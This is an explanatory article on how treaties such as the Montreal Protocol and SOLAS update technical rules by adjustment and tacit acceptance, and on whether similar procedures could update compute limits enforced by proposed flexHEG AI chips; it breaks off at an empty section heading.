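# Treaty procedures for updating technical rules, and whether they could update AI rules enforced by chips

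## Why treaties and chips both need a way to change their rules

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Treaties on technical subjects specify details such as how much of a chemical a country may produce, what equipment a ship must carry, and which substances need a permit before export. These details go out of date much faster than the treaties' broader commitments. Several treaties therefore have a procedure for changing the details without every state ratifying every change. States use such procedures to update the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the ship-safety convention SOLAS, and the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport.

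Researchers have proposed AI chips with a tamper-resistant component that would enforce internationally agreed rules and accept new rules only with the right signatures. The proposal is new, and in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect that the engineering could take several years. If states ever relied on such chips, the rules inside them would become outdated, as treaty rules do, and the states would have to agree on a way to replace them.

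### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first settle the treaty's text. Unless they have agreed on another voting rule, two thirds of the states present and voting at the conference can adopt it, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty.

Governments then sign the treaty. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that if a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the treaty's obligations, but must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat its purpose. Ratification commits the state. In many countries the government needs parliament's approval to ratify, which is one reason ratification can take years.

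A state that has ratified a treaty may not yet be bound by it, because the treaty also has to enter into force, usually once a set number of states have joined. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules for making and changing treaties, calls a state that has consented to a treaty a "contracting State" and calls it a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. The conference in Vienna adopted the convention on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later.

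### The default: an amendment binds only the states that accept it

Changing a treaty means going through much of this again. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies to treaties that have no amendment procedure of their own. Whoever wants an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each of them has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. Under paragraph 4, the resulting agreement does not bind a party that does not join it (text reproduced in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human-rights institute).

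Suppose states A, B and C belong to a treaty that caps production of some chemical at 100 tonnes a year, and an amendment lowers the cap to 50. A and B accept the amendment and C does not. The 50-tonne cap then applies between A and B, while the 100-tonne cap still applies between A and C. If D joins later without expressing a different intention, it counts as a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C.

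Most treaties have an amendment clause, and most of those clauses likewise bind only the states that accept an amendment. The United Nations handbook attributes this to states' reluctance to be bound by amendments they have not accepted, and acknowledges that it creates two regimes under one treaty. Sometimes the result makes no sense. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its supervisory committee from ten experts to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, but under the convention's wording it bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had ten members for some countries and eighteen for others. In practice, the parties treated the amendment as binding on all of them.

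A committee can have only one size, so everyone had a reason to give way in that case. Getting states back under the same version of a rule is harder when the rule limits something they compete over.

### Why drafters put numbers in annexes

Drafters often avoid the default by dividing the treaty. They put the main commitments in the articles, which fall under the slow amendment rule, and the numbers, lists and specifications in a technical annex with a faster procedure. Governments will agree to a faster procedure only if nobody can use it to add new commitments, so treaties restrict what an annex may contain. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals limits its annexes to "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters".

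Treaties usually speed up changes by treating silence as consent. Under explicit acceptance, the traditional method, a change binds a state only after that state has formally accepted it. Under tacit acceptance, a change that the parties have adopted counts as accepted on a set date unless enough states object first. The effect of an objection varies. For most annex changes under the Rotterdam Convention, a state has a year to object, and its objection exempts only itself. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, as it stood in 2003, a single country applying a regulation could block a change to it for all the countries applying it by objecting within three months.

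Some numbers are too important to change by the quick route. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases allowed tacit acceptance for annexes in general but excluded Annex B, which held each country's emissions target. The parties could adopt a change to that annex only with the written consent of the country concerned. The targets looked like technical details, but they were the core of the agreement. The same could be true of a limit on how much computation an AI developer may use, since it would determine who may build the most powerful models. A treaty therefore needs a way to decide which changes count as technical. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, the Executive Council would decide, or the conference of all the parties if any party objected to the council's view.

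### Four dates that people confuse

News reports often describe a new rule as "agreed" or "in effect" without saying which of four events has happened.

| Date | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The parties settle the wording of a change, by consensus or by vote | The text is final, but no state owes anything new |
| Acceptance | A state ratifies the change, or the period for objections runs out | The state has consented |
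| Entry into force | The treaty's condition comes true, for example a number of acceptances or a fixed date | The state owes compliance to the other parties |
| Application in national law | A legislature or agency writes the change into domestic rules and enforces them | Companies and individuals have to comply |

The word "acceptance" causes most of the confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean a document that a state files, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Under tacit acceptance, states don't have to file anything, and acceptance happens on a set date.

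It can also be unclear when an amendment enters into force. Many treaties require acceptance by two thirds of the parties without specifying whether that means the parties when the amendment was adopted or the parties now. When the treaty doesn't specify, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the records of more than 500 treaties, counts the parties at the time of acceptance. If a treaty had 150 parties when they adopted an amendment and has 180 today, the amendment needs 120 acceptances instead of 100. The handbook calls this the "moving target" approach and recommends that drafters avoid the problem by stating in the treaty which parties count.

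Unless a treaty sets a timetable, each government decides when to apply a change in its national law. Some legislate before the change enters into force, and others do so years afterwards or not at all. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law by itself, but someone still has to inspect and prosecute. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, obliges each party to take measures to prevent and punish violations, so each country applies the convention to waste shippers through its own laws and inspectors.

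### A rule inside a chip

Training an AI model means running a very large number of calculations, spread over many specialised chips, that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights). The standard unit for measuring the total computation in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers used in AI. A compute threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

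Under one possible rule, a chip would not take part in a training run above 10^26 FLOP unless the model had passed a safety check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives this rule as an example of what states could agree to enforce through chips. The paper does not specify a threshold, and the 10^26 figure is only for illustration.

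The design behind it is called flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller guarantee processor, and everything going to and from the AI chip would pass through that processor. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys inside. The guarantee processor would hold a ruleset, the rules it currently enforces, and check the chip's work against it.

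For a FLOP limit, the check is mostly bookkeeping. Each guarantee processor counts the operations in a piece of work and attaches the count to the result as a signed receipt. The next processor adds its own count and passes the receipt on, so the receipts lead back to the random numbers from which training began. If three groups of chips have contributed 4 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is under the limit. Another 10^25 would take the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the guarantee processors block the next stretch of training unless they have proof that the condition has been met. The proof could be the result of a standard test that the chips ran themselves, or a licence, which is a cryptographic document that an authority issues to a developer who has passed an audit.

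The bookkeeping has to track which computation fed which result, or it would count some work twice when results merge. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a developer might bring in outside computation disguised as training data, a problem they consider unsolved but probably solvable. A more basic limit is that a chip can't observe the purpose of a calculation. Searching a computer system for weaknesses looks the same to a chip whether the person wants to repair them or exploit them. Chips are therefore best at enforcing rules about quantities, which also go out of date fastest.

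### Which numbers would need revising

A FLOP total stands in for something that is harder to measure, namely what the finished model can do. The link between the two loosens as researchers find more efficient training methods, because the same ability then takes less computation. Let e(t) stand for how many times more efficient the methods of year t are than those in use when states set the limit, and let L(0) be the original limit. To go on catching models of the same ability, the limit has to fall over time:

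L(t) = L(0) / e(t)

If methods become four times as efficient, a limit of 10^26 FLOP has to drop to 2.5 × 10^25. Otherwise, a developer can train, without any check, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP under the old methods. This is a simplification, because real efficiency gains vary with scale. A cap on FLOP does nothing to stop such progress, and Aarne and Petrie observe that AI systems already appear to be speeding it up.

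Critics have used this argument against compute-based rules in general. Aarne and Petrie answer that most efficiency gains also help the largest training runs, so the developers with the most computation stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences against what smaller developers' models can do. On that view, rules need only cover the most advanced models at any given time. But how a limit should change depends on its purpose. A limit meant to control a particular dangerous ability should go down as methods improve, while one meant to single out the few most advanced models should go up as the biggest runs grow. States would need to agree on the purpose before they could agree on any revision, and a faster voting procedure would not settle that.

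The limits on cluster size and network bandwidth would also need review. Cluster size is the number of chips that may work together without further checks. Petrie and colleagues suggest leaving small clusters alone, on the ground that they could do nothing highly dangerous, but what counts as small depends on current AI methods. A small cluster is harmless only if its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one, so a training technique that needs less communication would make an existing bandwidth cap too high.

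The remaining setting is the list of permitted workloads, which are specific jobs that authorities have approved in advance, such as running a known model with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues warn that an irrevocable approval is risky because people may discover how a model can be misused long after its release.

Developers will also look for ways around any fixed setting. One method is to train several smaller models, each under the limit, and route every question to whichever model handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, and they would allow for it when setting the limits. Rules about the chips themselves have already been circumvented. The United States revised its export-control definition of an AI chip in October 2023. Aarne and Petrie judge that the revision covered the relevant chips, after which widespread smuggling replaced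 legal circumvention.

### Applied by governments, or installed

Treaties and chips share this problem, but they differ in what happens after the decision to change a rule. When the parties to a treaty lower a limit, the new figure binds a factory or shipping line only after governments apply it, and a government that is slow, short of inspectors or quietly opposed can leave the old figure in place for years. When the approved signers lower a limit in a chip's ruleset, it takes effect on the chip as soon as the update is installed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering volume in the same series, describes a guarantee processor that accepts only updates from the appropriate stakeholders. An expiry date on the old ruleset could keep an owner from declining the new one.

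Chips therefore apply a new rule almost as soon as it enters into force, whereas under a treaty entry into force and application are separate events. If a government votes for a lower limit and then does nothing, the update still changes what the chips on its territory will run. The same happens if the government votes against the limit, provided the update gathers enough signatures without it.

This holds only for rules stored on the chip. Governments would still have to negotiate which chips must contain a guarantee processor, and Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without one. They expect states to continuously renegotiate which chips need one.

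Fast updates can also disrupt training that is already under way. Suppose a developer has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model under the 10^26 limit when an update lowers the limit to 2.5 × 10^25. The guarantee processors would block the next step of a run that was lawful the day before. A shipowner can use the months between adoption and entry into force to refit a vessel. The developer would have time to adjust only if the signers had written a later starting date into the update.

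## The Montreal Protocol: adjustments that bind every party

States concluded the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first chemicals it controlled included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume in a year, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Once a chemical is on the Protocol's lists, the parties can tighten its limit by a procedure called adjustment. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it.

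### From assessment to binding limit

The procedure is in Article 2, paragraph 9. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat, prints both the 1987 version and a later one in its *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

The parties must base an adjustment on an assessment of the existing limits. Article 6 requires these assessments at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The parties must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Paragraph 9 of Article 2 does not oblige the parties to follow the panels' recommendations.

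The secretariat must send any proposal to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. A proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. "Developing countries" here means only those whose yearly consumption of the original chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms a person. Article 5 gives them ten extra years to meet the limits.

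If 150 parties vote and 100 of them are developing countries in this sense, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and 26 from the other 50. Neither group can adopt it alone, even though the developing countries have 100 votes. Abstentions don't count as votes. An organisation such as the European Union can vote for its members, casting as many votes as it has member states in the treaty.

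The 1987 rule also required two thirds of the parties present and voting, but those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few heavy consumers could therefore block a change, and a heavy consumer that stayed away from the vote made the threshold harder to reach. The amendment that the parties adopted in London in 1990 replaced the consumption requirement with the two majorities (UNEP, *The London Amendment*, 1990). The 1987 text also scheduled CFC limits to fall to half of the 1986 level in 1998 unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

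The parties are not known to have used the last-resort vote for an adjustment. The possibility of a vote may still affect negotiations, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise.

After the parties adopt an adjustment, the United Nations Secretary-General notifies them. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. They don't have to ratify it, and they have no period in which to object. The Protocol also forbids reservations, the statements by which a state joining a treaty excludes some of its terms. A government that wants to avoid a particular adjustment therefore has to withdraw from the Protocol altogether.

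Governments that struggle to meet a limit have to seek relief under the Protocol itself. They can transfer production allowances to one another if their combined total stays within the limits, and the parties can agree to exempt uses they consider essential. A developing country can also notify the secretariat that it can't comply because promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties may not start the non-compliance procedure against it while they consider its case.

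### What an adjustment can't do

An adjustment may change either the scope, amount and timing of the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls, or the table of ozone-depleting potentials, which rates how much damage a tonne of each chemical does to the ozone layer. CFC-11 has a factor of 1 and the fire-fighting gas halon-1301 a factor of 10, so each tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten tonnes against a country's limit for its group of chemicals. Adding a new chemical, or a new kind of duty, takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

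The line between adjustments and amendments was less clear at first. Under the 1987 text, a decision to add a chemical became effective once two thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that provision. At the same meeting, the parties adjusted the limits on the original chemicals and used the amendment to add new ones, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and to set up a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. Changing the voting rule itself also required an amendment.

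The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali on 15 October 2016, made a change too large for adjustment. It brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Protocol. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment, reproduced in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), lists eighteen HFCs and requires most developed countries to cut consumption to 90 per cent of a baseline from 2019, 60 per cent from 2024 and 15 per cent from 2036. Developing countries follow later schedules. Factories must also destroy their by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable, and governments must license HFC imports and exports.

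The Kigali Amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. A state that hasn't ratified it has no HFC limits, so adjusting those limits doesn't change that state's obligations. But staying out will restrict a state's trade, because parties to the amendment must stop trading HFCs with states that have not joined it, from 2033 or once seventy parties have ratified, whichever comes later. Earlier amendments had similar trade bans.

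The parties brought HFCs in by the slow procedure and made them adjustable by the fast one. The Kigali Amendment extended paragraph 9 to global warming potentials, the factors that convert a tonne of gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over a hundred years. HFC limits are set in carbon dioxide equivalents, so these factors determine how many tonnes of each gas a country can use. HFC-134a has a factor of 1,430 and HFC-32 one of 675, so a country with a limit of 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent can use 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a or about 2,120 tonnes of HFC-32. If its limit is based on past use of HFC-134a and it now relies on HFC-32, raising the factor for HFC-32 would reduce the amount it could use, even though every percentage in the schedule would stay the same. Some older chemicals on the lists have no warming factor yet and count as zero until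 the parties supply one by adjustment.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

Between 1990 and 1999 the parties adopted five rounds of adjustments and four amendments. The dates of entry into force and the ratification counts come from UNEP's handbook.

| Meeting | Adjustments in force for all parties | Amendment in force for those that ratified | Ratifications by 28 November 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 | 164 |
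| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 23 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 | 142 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | No amendment | |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 4 June 1998 | 10 November 1999 | 84 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 25 February 2002 | 41 |

The adjustments took between eight and ten months to enter into force, and the amendments took between 19 and 27. They differed more in how many states they covered. The parties adopted the Montreal adjustments and the Montreal Amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments bound every party by the following summer, but only 84 parties had ratified the amendment five years after the meeting.

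The first two rounds of adjustments made most of the changes to the CFC limits. The 1987 text allowed countries not classed as developing to consume in 1996 up to 80 per cent of what they had consumed in 1986. London cut that to 50 per cent, and Copenhagen cut it to zero, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. Copenhagen also accelerated the schedules for chemicals that the London Amendment had added two years earlier, moving the end date for carbon tetrachloride from 2000 to 1996 and for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996.

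In Vienna the parties set the first cuts in methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting, and lowered its listed ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. They also reduced the allowance for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less damaging substitutes for CFCs, by changing one number in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* gives the wording of these changes. The Montreal round of 1997 accelerated the methyl bromide schedule. Earlier schedules had let developed countries keep making banned chemicals for developing countries' basic needs. The Beijing adjustments put that production on a declining schedule, with CFC production for this purpose ending by 2010.

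Adjustments then became less frequent, and as of June 2026 UNEP's running list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, included only two later rounds. The first, adopted in Montreal in 2007, accelerated the phase-out of HCFCs. The second, adopted in Quito on 9 November 2018, loosened the rules. It entered into force on 21 June 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023). Developed countries could already use a small remaining quantity of HCFCs to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that existed on 1 January 2020. In Quito, the parties also allowed HCFCs for servicing existing fire-protection equipment, as solvents for making rocket engines, and in medical aerosols for burns, and gave developing countries the same exceptions from 2030.

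A procedure that binds every party without ratification can therefore loosen limits as well as tighten them, so the parties can correct a limit that turns out to be impractical. That probably makes the limits easier to accept in the first place, since a government can hope to get a mistake fixed without waiting years for an amendment.

### Methyl bromide in 1997

The 1997 adjustment to the methyl bromide schedule illustrates the whole procedure. The schedule agreed in Vienna in 1995 would have ended developed countries' consumption in 2010. The Montreal adjustment moved that date to 2005 and brought every earlier step forward. The figures below are percentages of a country's 1991 consumption, excluding quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the limits do not cover.

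| Years | Vienna schedule | Montreal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1998 | 100 | 100 |
| 1999 and 2000 | 100 | 75 |
| 2001 and 2002 | 75 | 50 |
| 2003 and 2004 | 75 | 30 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 50 | 0 |
| From 2010 | 0 | 0 |

From 1999 to 2009, the Vienna schedule would have allowed a country that consumed 100 tonnes in 1991 to use 200 + 150 + 150 + 250 = 750 tonnes. The Montreal schedule allowed it 150 + 100 + 60 = 310 tonnes, a reduction of almost three fifths. The Vienna adjustments required developing countries to freeze their consumption from 2002 but set no date for ending it. The Montreal adjustments required them to cut it by a fifth in 2005 and to zero in 2015. The Montreal text also loosened one rule, widening the Vienna exemption for "critical agricultural uses" by dropping the word "agricultural".

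The meeting ran from 15 to 17 September 1997, so the secretariat had to circulate the proposal by the middle of March. The notice to governments is dated 5 December 1997 in the University of Oregon's copy, eleven weeks after the meeting closed. The adjustment entered into force six months later, on 4 June 1998, eight and a half months after adoption and nearly fifteen months after the last day for circulating the proposal. The first tighter limit applied from 1 January 1999, which gave governments and growers almost seven more months to prepare.

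### How an adjustment reaches American companies

The United States applies adjustments to companies through the Clean Air Act, which Congress amended in 1990 to include the Protocol's terms. Under Section 606, if the parties modify the Protocol to phase out a chemical faster than the Act does, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue regulations with a faster schedule. The Act defines the Protocol to include every adjustment the parties have adopted and every amendment in force.

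Congress dealt with methyl bromide separately. It ordered the EPA to end production on a schedule in accordance with, but no stricter than, the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998. The 1997 adjustment had taken effect four months earlier, so Congress knew what timetable it was adopting. Under that wording, if the parties had tightened the schedule again in 2000, the EPA would have had to keep to the 1998 version until Congress changed the law.

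The ban had an exception for uses that the parties agreed were critical. This exception led to the main American case on the legal force of the parties' decisions, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Randolph's opinion (2006) gives the facts. In February 2003 the United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked that November. Their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on such matters, but they called an extraordinary meeting instead, and in March 2004 they agreed on 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be new production and consumption, and 1,283 would come from existing stocks. They also called on each country to approve new production only where stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need.

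The EPA's regulation authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The NRDC argued that the agency had ignored an existing stockpile, had let other users draw on it, and had never checked whether the exemption was the smallest feasible. On the court's reading of the record, the stockpile was probably at least as large as the whole American exemption for 2005. The Clean Air Act allows exemptions only to the extent that they are consistent with the Protocol, so the NRDC reasoned that the parties' conditions limited the EPA's powers.

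On 29 August 2006 the court rejected the claim. It held that the parties' decisions, which it described as side agreements reached by consensus after ratification, are not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts can't enforce them. The Protocol allowed exemptions for uses the parties might agree on and left the conditions for later, which the court called an "agreement to agree". Randolph imagined that the United States made a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and that the countries' representatives later agreed on a maximum speed of 45 miles an hour. He wrote that no one would think this had changed American law. The court said that countries that believed the United States had broken its promises could take it up in negotiations.

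The court's second reason was constitutional. If the decisions were law, then Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court chose a reading of the statute that avoided deciding whether this would be unconstitutional. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classes these remarks as dicta, comments that don't bind later courts. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and based it on the Protocol not making the decisions binding in domestic courts and the decisions not interpreting any ambiguous term in it. Some lawyers doubted the wider reasoning. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published a week after the ruling, questioned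 whether such decisions are only political commitments.

The court did not consider whether a court could enforce an adjustment directly, because both sides agreed that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments. It noted in two footnotes that the parties can make adjustments without ratification and that Congress had included them in its definition of the Protocol. The ban to which the exemptions applied came from the 1997 adjustment. The court treated that ban as part of the Protocol, though Congress had already adopted its schedule by statute.

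There are good arguments on both sides. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis than the decisions in the case, because the Protocol expressly makes them binding on all parties and Congress named them in the Clean Air Act. The Senate also consented to a treaty that already contained the adjustment procedure. But the constitutional worry applies to adjustments at least as strongly, since they change the treaty's text without a signature or a Senate vote. American courts may never have to settle the question as long as the EPA turns each adjustment into a regulation under the Act, because companies must obey the regulation whatever the adjustment's legal status.

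## SOLAS: ship-safety rules that take effect unless enough states object

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a government can refuse a change and stay in the treaty if it objects in time. If it does nothing, the change binds it. By contrast, a government that opposes an adopted Montreal adjustment must accept the new limit or leave the treaty. States adopted the SOLAS procedure in 1974, after no amendment had entered into force under the previous one.

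### Why the old procedure failed

SOLAS sets minimum standards for building, equipping and running merchant ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and wrote new versions in 1929, 1948 and 1960. The 1960 version was the first major task of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It took nearly five years to enter into force, from 17 June 1960 to 26 May 1965, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, an entry in a legal database on shipping treaties. The UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* reports that the plan was to keep this version up to date with periodic amendments.

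Under the 1960 SOLAS convention, an amendment needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. States adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, IMO's account of how its treaties work. The same account describes the convention as having been amended six times, but states had only agreed on the wording of those amendments.

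IMO attributes the delays to the percentage rule. Once a treaty has many parties, amending it takes more acceptances than bringing it into force did. The 1974 version of SOLAS, for example, needed 25 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant shipping to enter into force. If it had 150 parties and a two-thirds rule, an amendment would need 100 acceptances. An amendment could fail under that rule without any government opposing it, because not getting round to accepting it had the same effect as refusing.

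In 1974 states adopted a new convention that included all the stalled amendments, so a government accepted them together by joining. The convention entered into force on 25 May 1980. A rule that states agreed on in 1966 therefore did not bind anyone under SOLAS for more than thirteen years.

### The procedure in Article VIII

The 1974 SOLAS convention began counting a party's silence as acceptance of amendments to the technical annex. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, sets out this procedure, called tacit acceptance. A government sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to SOLAS can take part, even if it doesn't belong to IMO. The committee adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present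 and voting, with at least a third of all parties present.

The Secretary-General then sends the amendment to every party, which starts an objection period, normally two years. The committee can set a different period, of at least one year, by a two-thirds vote when it adopts the amendment. Unless enough states object, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later.

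Objections stop an amendment for everyone in either of two cases:

- more than one third of the parties object, or
- the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.

Suppose SOLAS has 160 parties. At least 54 must be present for a vote, and if exactly 54 attend and all of them vote, 36 can adopt an amendment. After that, 54 objections would block it, whatever the objectors' tonnage. Under the 1960 rule, the same amendment would have needed 107 acceptances. If 30 governments accept it, 10 object and 120 do nothing, it fails under the old rule but binds 150 states under the new one, as long as the ten objectors have less than half of the world's tonnage.

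Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and a ship counts towards the fleet of the state whose flag it flies. Owners register many ships in a few states, such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, so a small group of governments could reach the tonnage threshold. A country with much sea trade but few registered ships would add little to it. The threshold gives extra weight to the states whose ships would have to follow the rule. A threshold based on computing power might work similarly in an AI treaty.

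An objection under SOLAS exempts the state that files it and counts towards the threshold for blocking the amendment. SOLAS thus combines the Rotterdam Convention's exemption with a weaker form of the veto in the 1958 agreement on vehicle parts. A state that objects only to exempt itself therefore still brings the amendment a little closer to failure. A state can withdraw its objection later, and the amendment then binds it too.

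A government that agrees with a rule but needs more time can temporarily exempt itself instead of objecting. It does this by notifying IMO before the amendment enters into force, and the exemption can last up to a year from that date. The committee can allow a longer exemption by a two-thirds vote when it adopts the amendment. Because the amendment enters into force six months after the objection period closes, a government that misses the deadline for objecting can still get an exemption.

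Amendments to the convention's articles, which include the amendment procedure itself, still need explicit rather than tacit acceptance. So do amendments to chapter I of the annex, which contains the general rules on surveys, certificates and inspections in port.

| | Annex, except chapter I | Articles and chapter I |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in the committee | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | Two thirds of the parties present and voting |
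| Acceptance | Happens at the end of the objection period | Happens when two thirds of all the parties have formally accepted |
| Effect of silence | Counts as consent | Counts as no consent |
| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | Six months after acceptance |
| States bound | All except those that objected | Only those that accepted |

The drafters kept the 1960 procedure for the provisions on how states bind themselves and check one another's ships. The committee therefore can't use the faster procedure to shorten the objection period below a year or lower a blocking threshold.

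Once an amendment to SOLAS counts as accepted, states that join later become parties to the amended convention and have no chance to object to the change.

### From adoption to entry into force

Article VIII also allows a conference of the parties to adopt amendments in place of the committee, by the same two-thirds majority. IMO has to call a conference if a party asks and at least a third of the parties agree. Conferences have adopted several of the larger changes, including the security rules that states drafted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These rules required ships and port facilities to have security plans and trained security officers.

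The conference adopted the security rules in December 2002. On the standard timetable, governments could have objected until about December 2004, and the rules would have entered into force in the middle of 2005. Instead, they entered into force on 1 July 2004. They were treated as accepted six months earlier, on 1 January 2004, so governments had just over a year to object, close to the minimum.

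A government that disliked the rules therefore had to object before 1 January 2004. Between then and 1 July 2004, it could only delay applying them, until 1 July 2005 at the latest. A government that said nothing had to comply from 1 July 2004, even if its legislature had never discussed the rules.

The committee usually writes these dates into the resolution that adopts an amendment. For example, one resolution amended the Life-Saving Appliance Code, which sets standards for equipment such as lifeboats and lifejackets. Under that resolution, the amendment would be accepted on 1 July 2015 unless enough governments objected first, and would enter into force on 1 January 2016. The text is in the UK government's *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020).

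The time between adoption and entry into force varies a good deal, as four sets of amendments show. The acceptance dates in the table follow from the six-month rule.

| Amendments | Adopted | Counted as accepted | In force | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship construction (chapter II-1) | April 1992 | 1 April 1994 | 1 October 1994 | 30 months |
| Security rules | December 2002 | 1 January 2004 | 1 July 2004 | 19 months |
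| Amendments of May 2016 | May 2016 | 1 July 2019 | 1 January 2020 | 43 months |
| Reporting of lost containers | May 2024 | 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 19 months |

According to IMO, SOLAS amendments generally take effect 18 to 24 months after adoption. The legal minimum is 18 months, made up of a one-year objection period and the six months that follow it. The first five rounds of Montreal adjustments, which had no objection period, took eight to ten months, so the right to object roughly doubles the wait. A proposal must also be circulated for six months before adoption, so a SOLAS amendment that goes through the committee takes at least two years, even if every government supports it from the start.

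### How often states object

Objections are rare. Among nearly sixty sets of amendments that governments adopted between 1981 and 2018, i-law records one objection and two cases in which an amendment took effect later for one state than for the others. On 7 December 1993, almost four months before the deadline, the United Kingdom objected to the ship-construction amendments of April 1992, which entered into force on schedule for other states. A set of amendments from December 1992 entered into force for Egypt on 1 October 1995, a year after the general date. Panama was exempt from one regulation until 1 January 1997, also a year after it took effect elsewhere. Both delays equal the longest temporary exemption that SOLAS allows.

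No SOLAS amendment is known to have reached either blocking threshold. These notes may be incomplete, though, and a list of amendments in force would leave out any that objections had stopped.

One explanation is that most of the amendments are technical improvements that few governments have reason to fight. Another is that governments oppose proposals earlier, in the committee, where a proposal without broad support either fails to get the two-thirds vote or is changed until it can. A government that expects to lose may also prefer to negotiate a later starting date or an exception for some of its ships, because objecting alone would exempt it without changing the rule for its competitors. The record therefore can't show how the thresholds would work if a large group of states opposed an amendment the committee had already adopted. States came closer to testing this in 2025 and 2026, when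 a climate measure led to a dispute over the similar procedure in MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships.

### One starting date every four years

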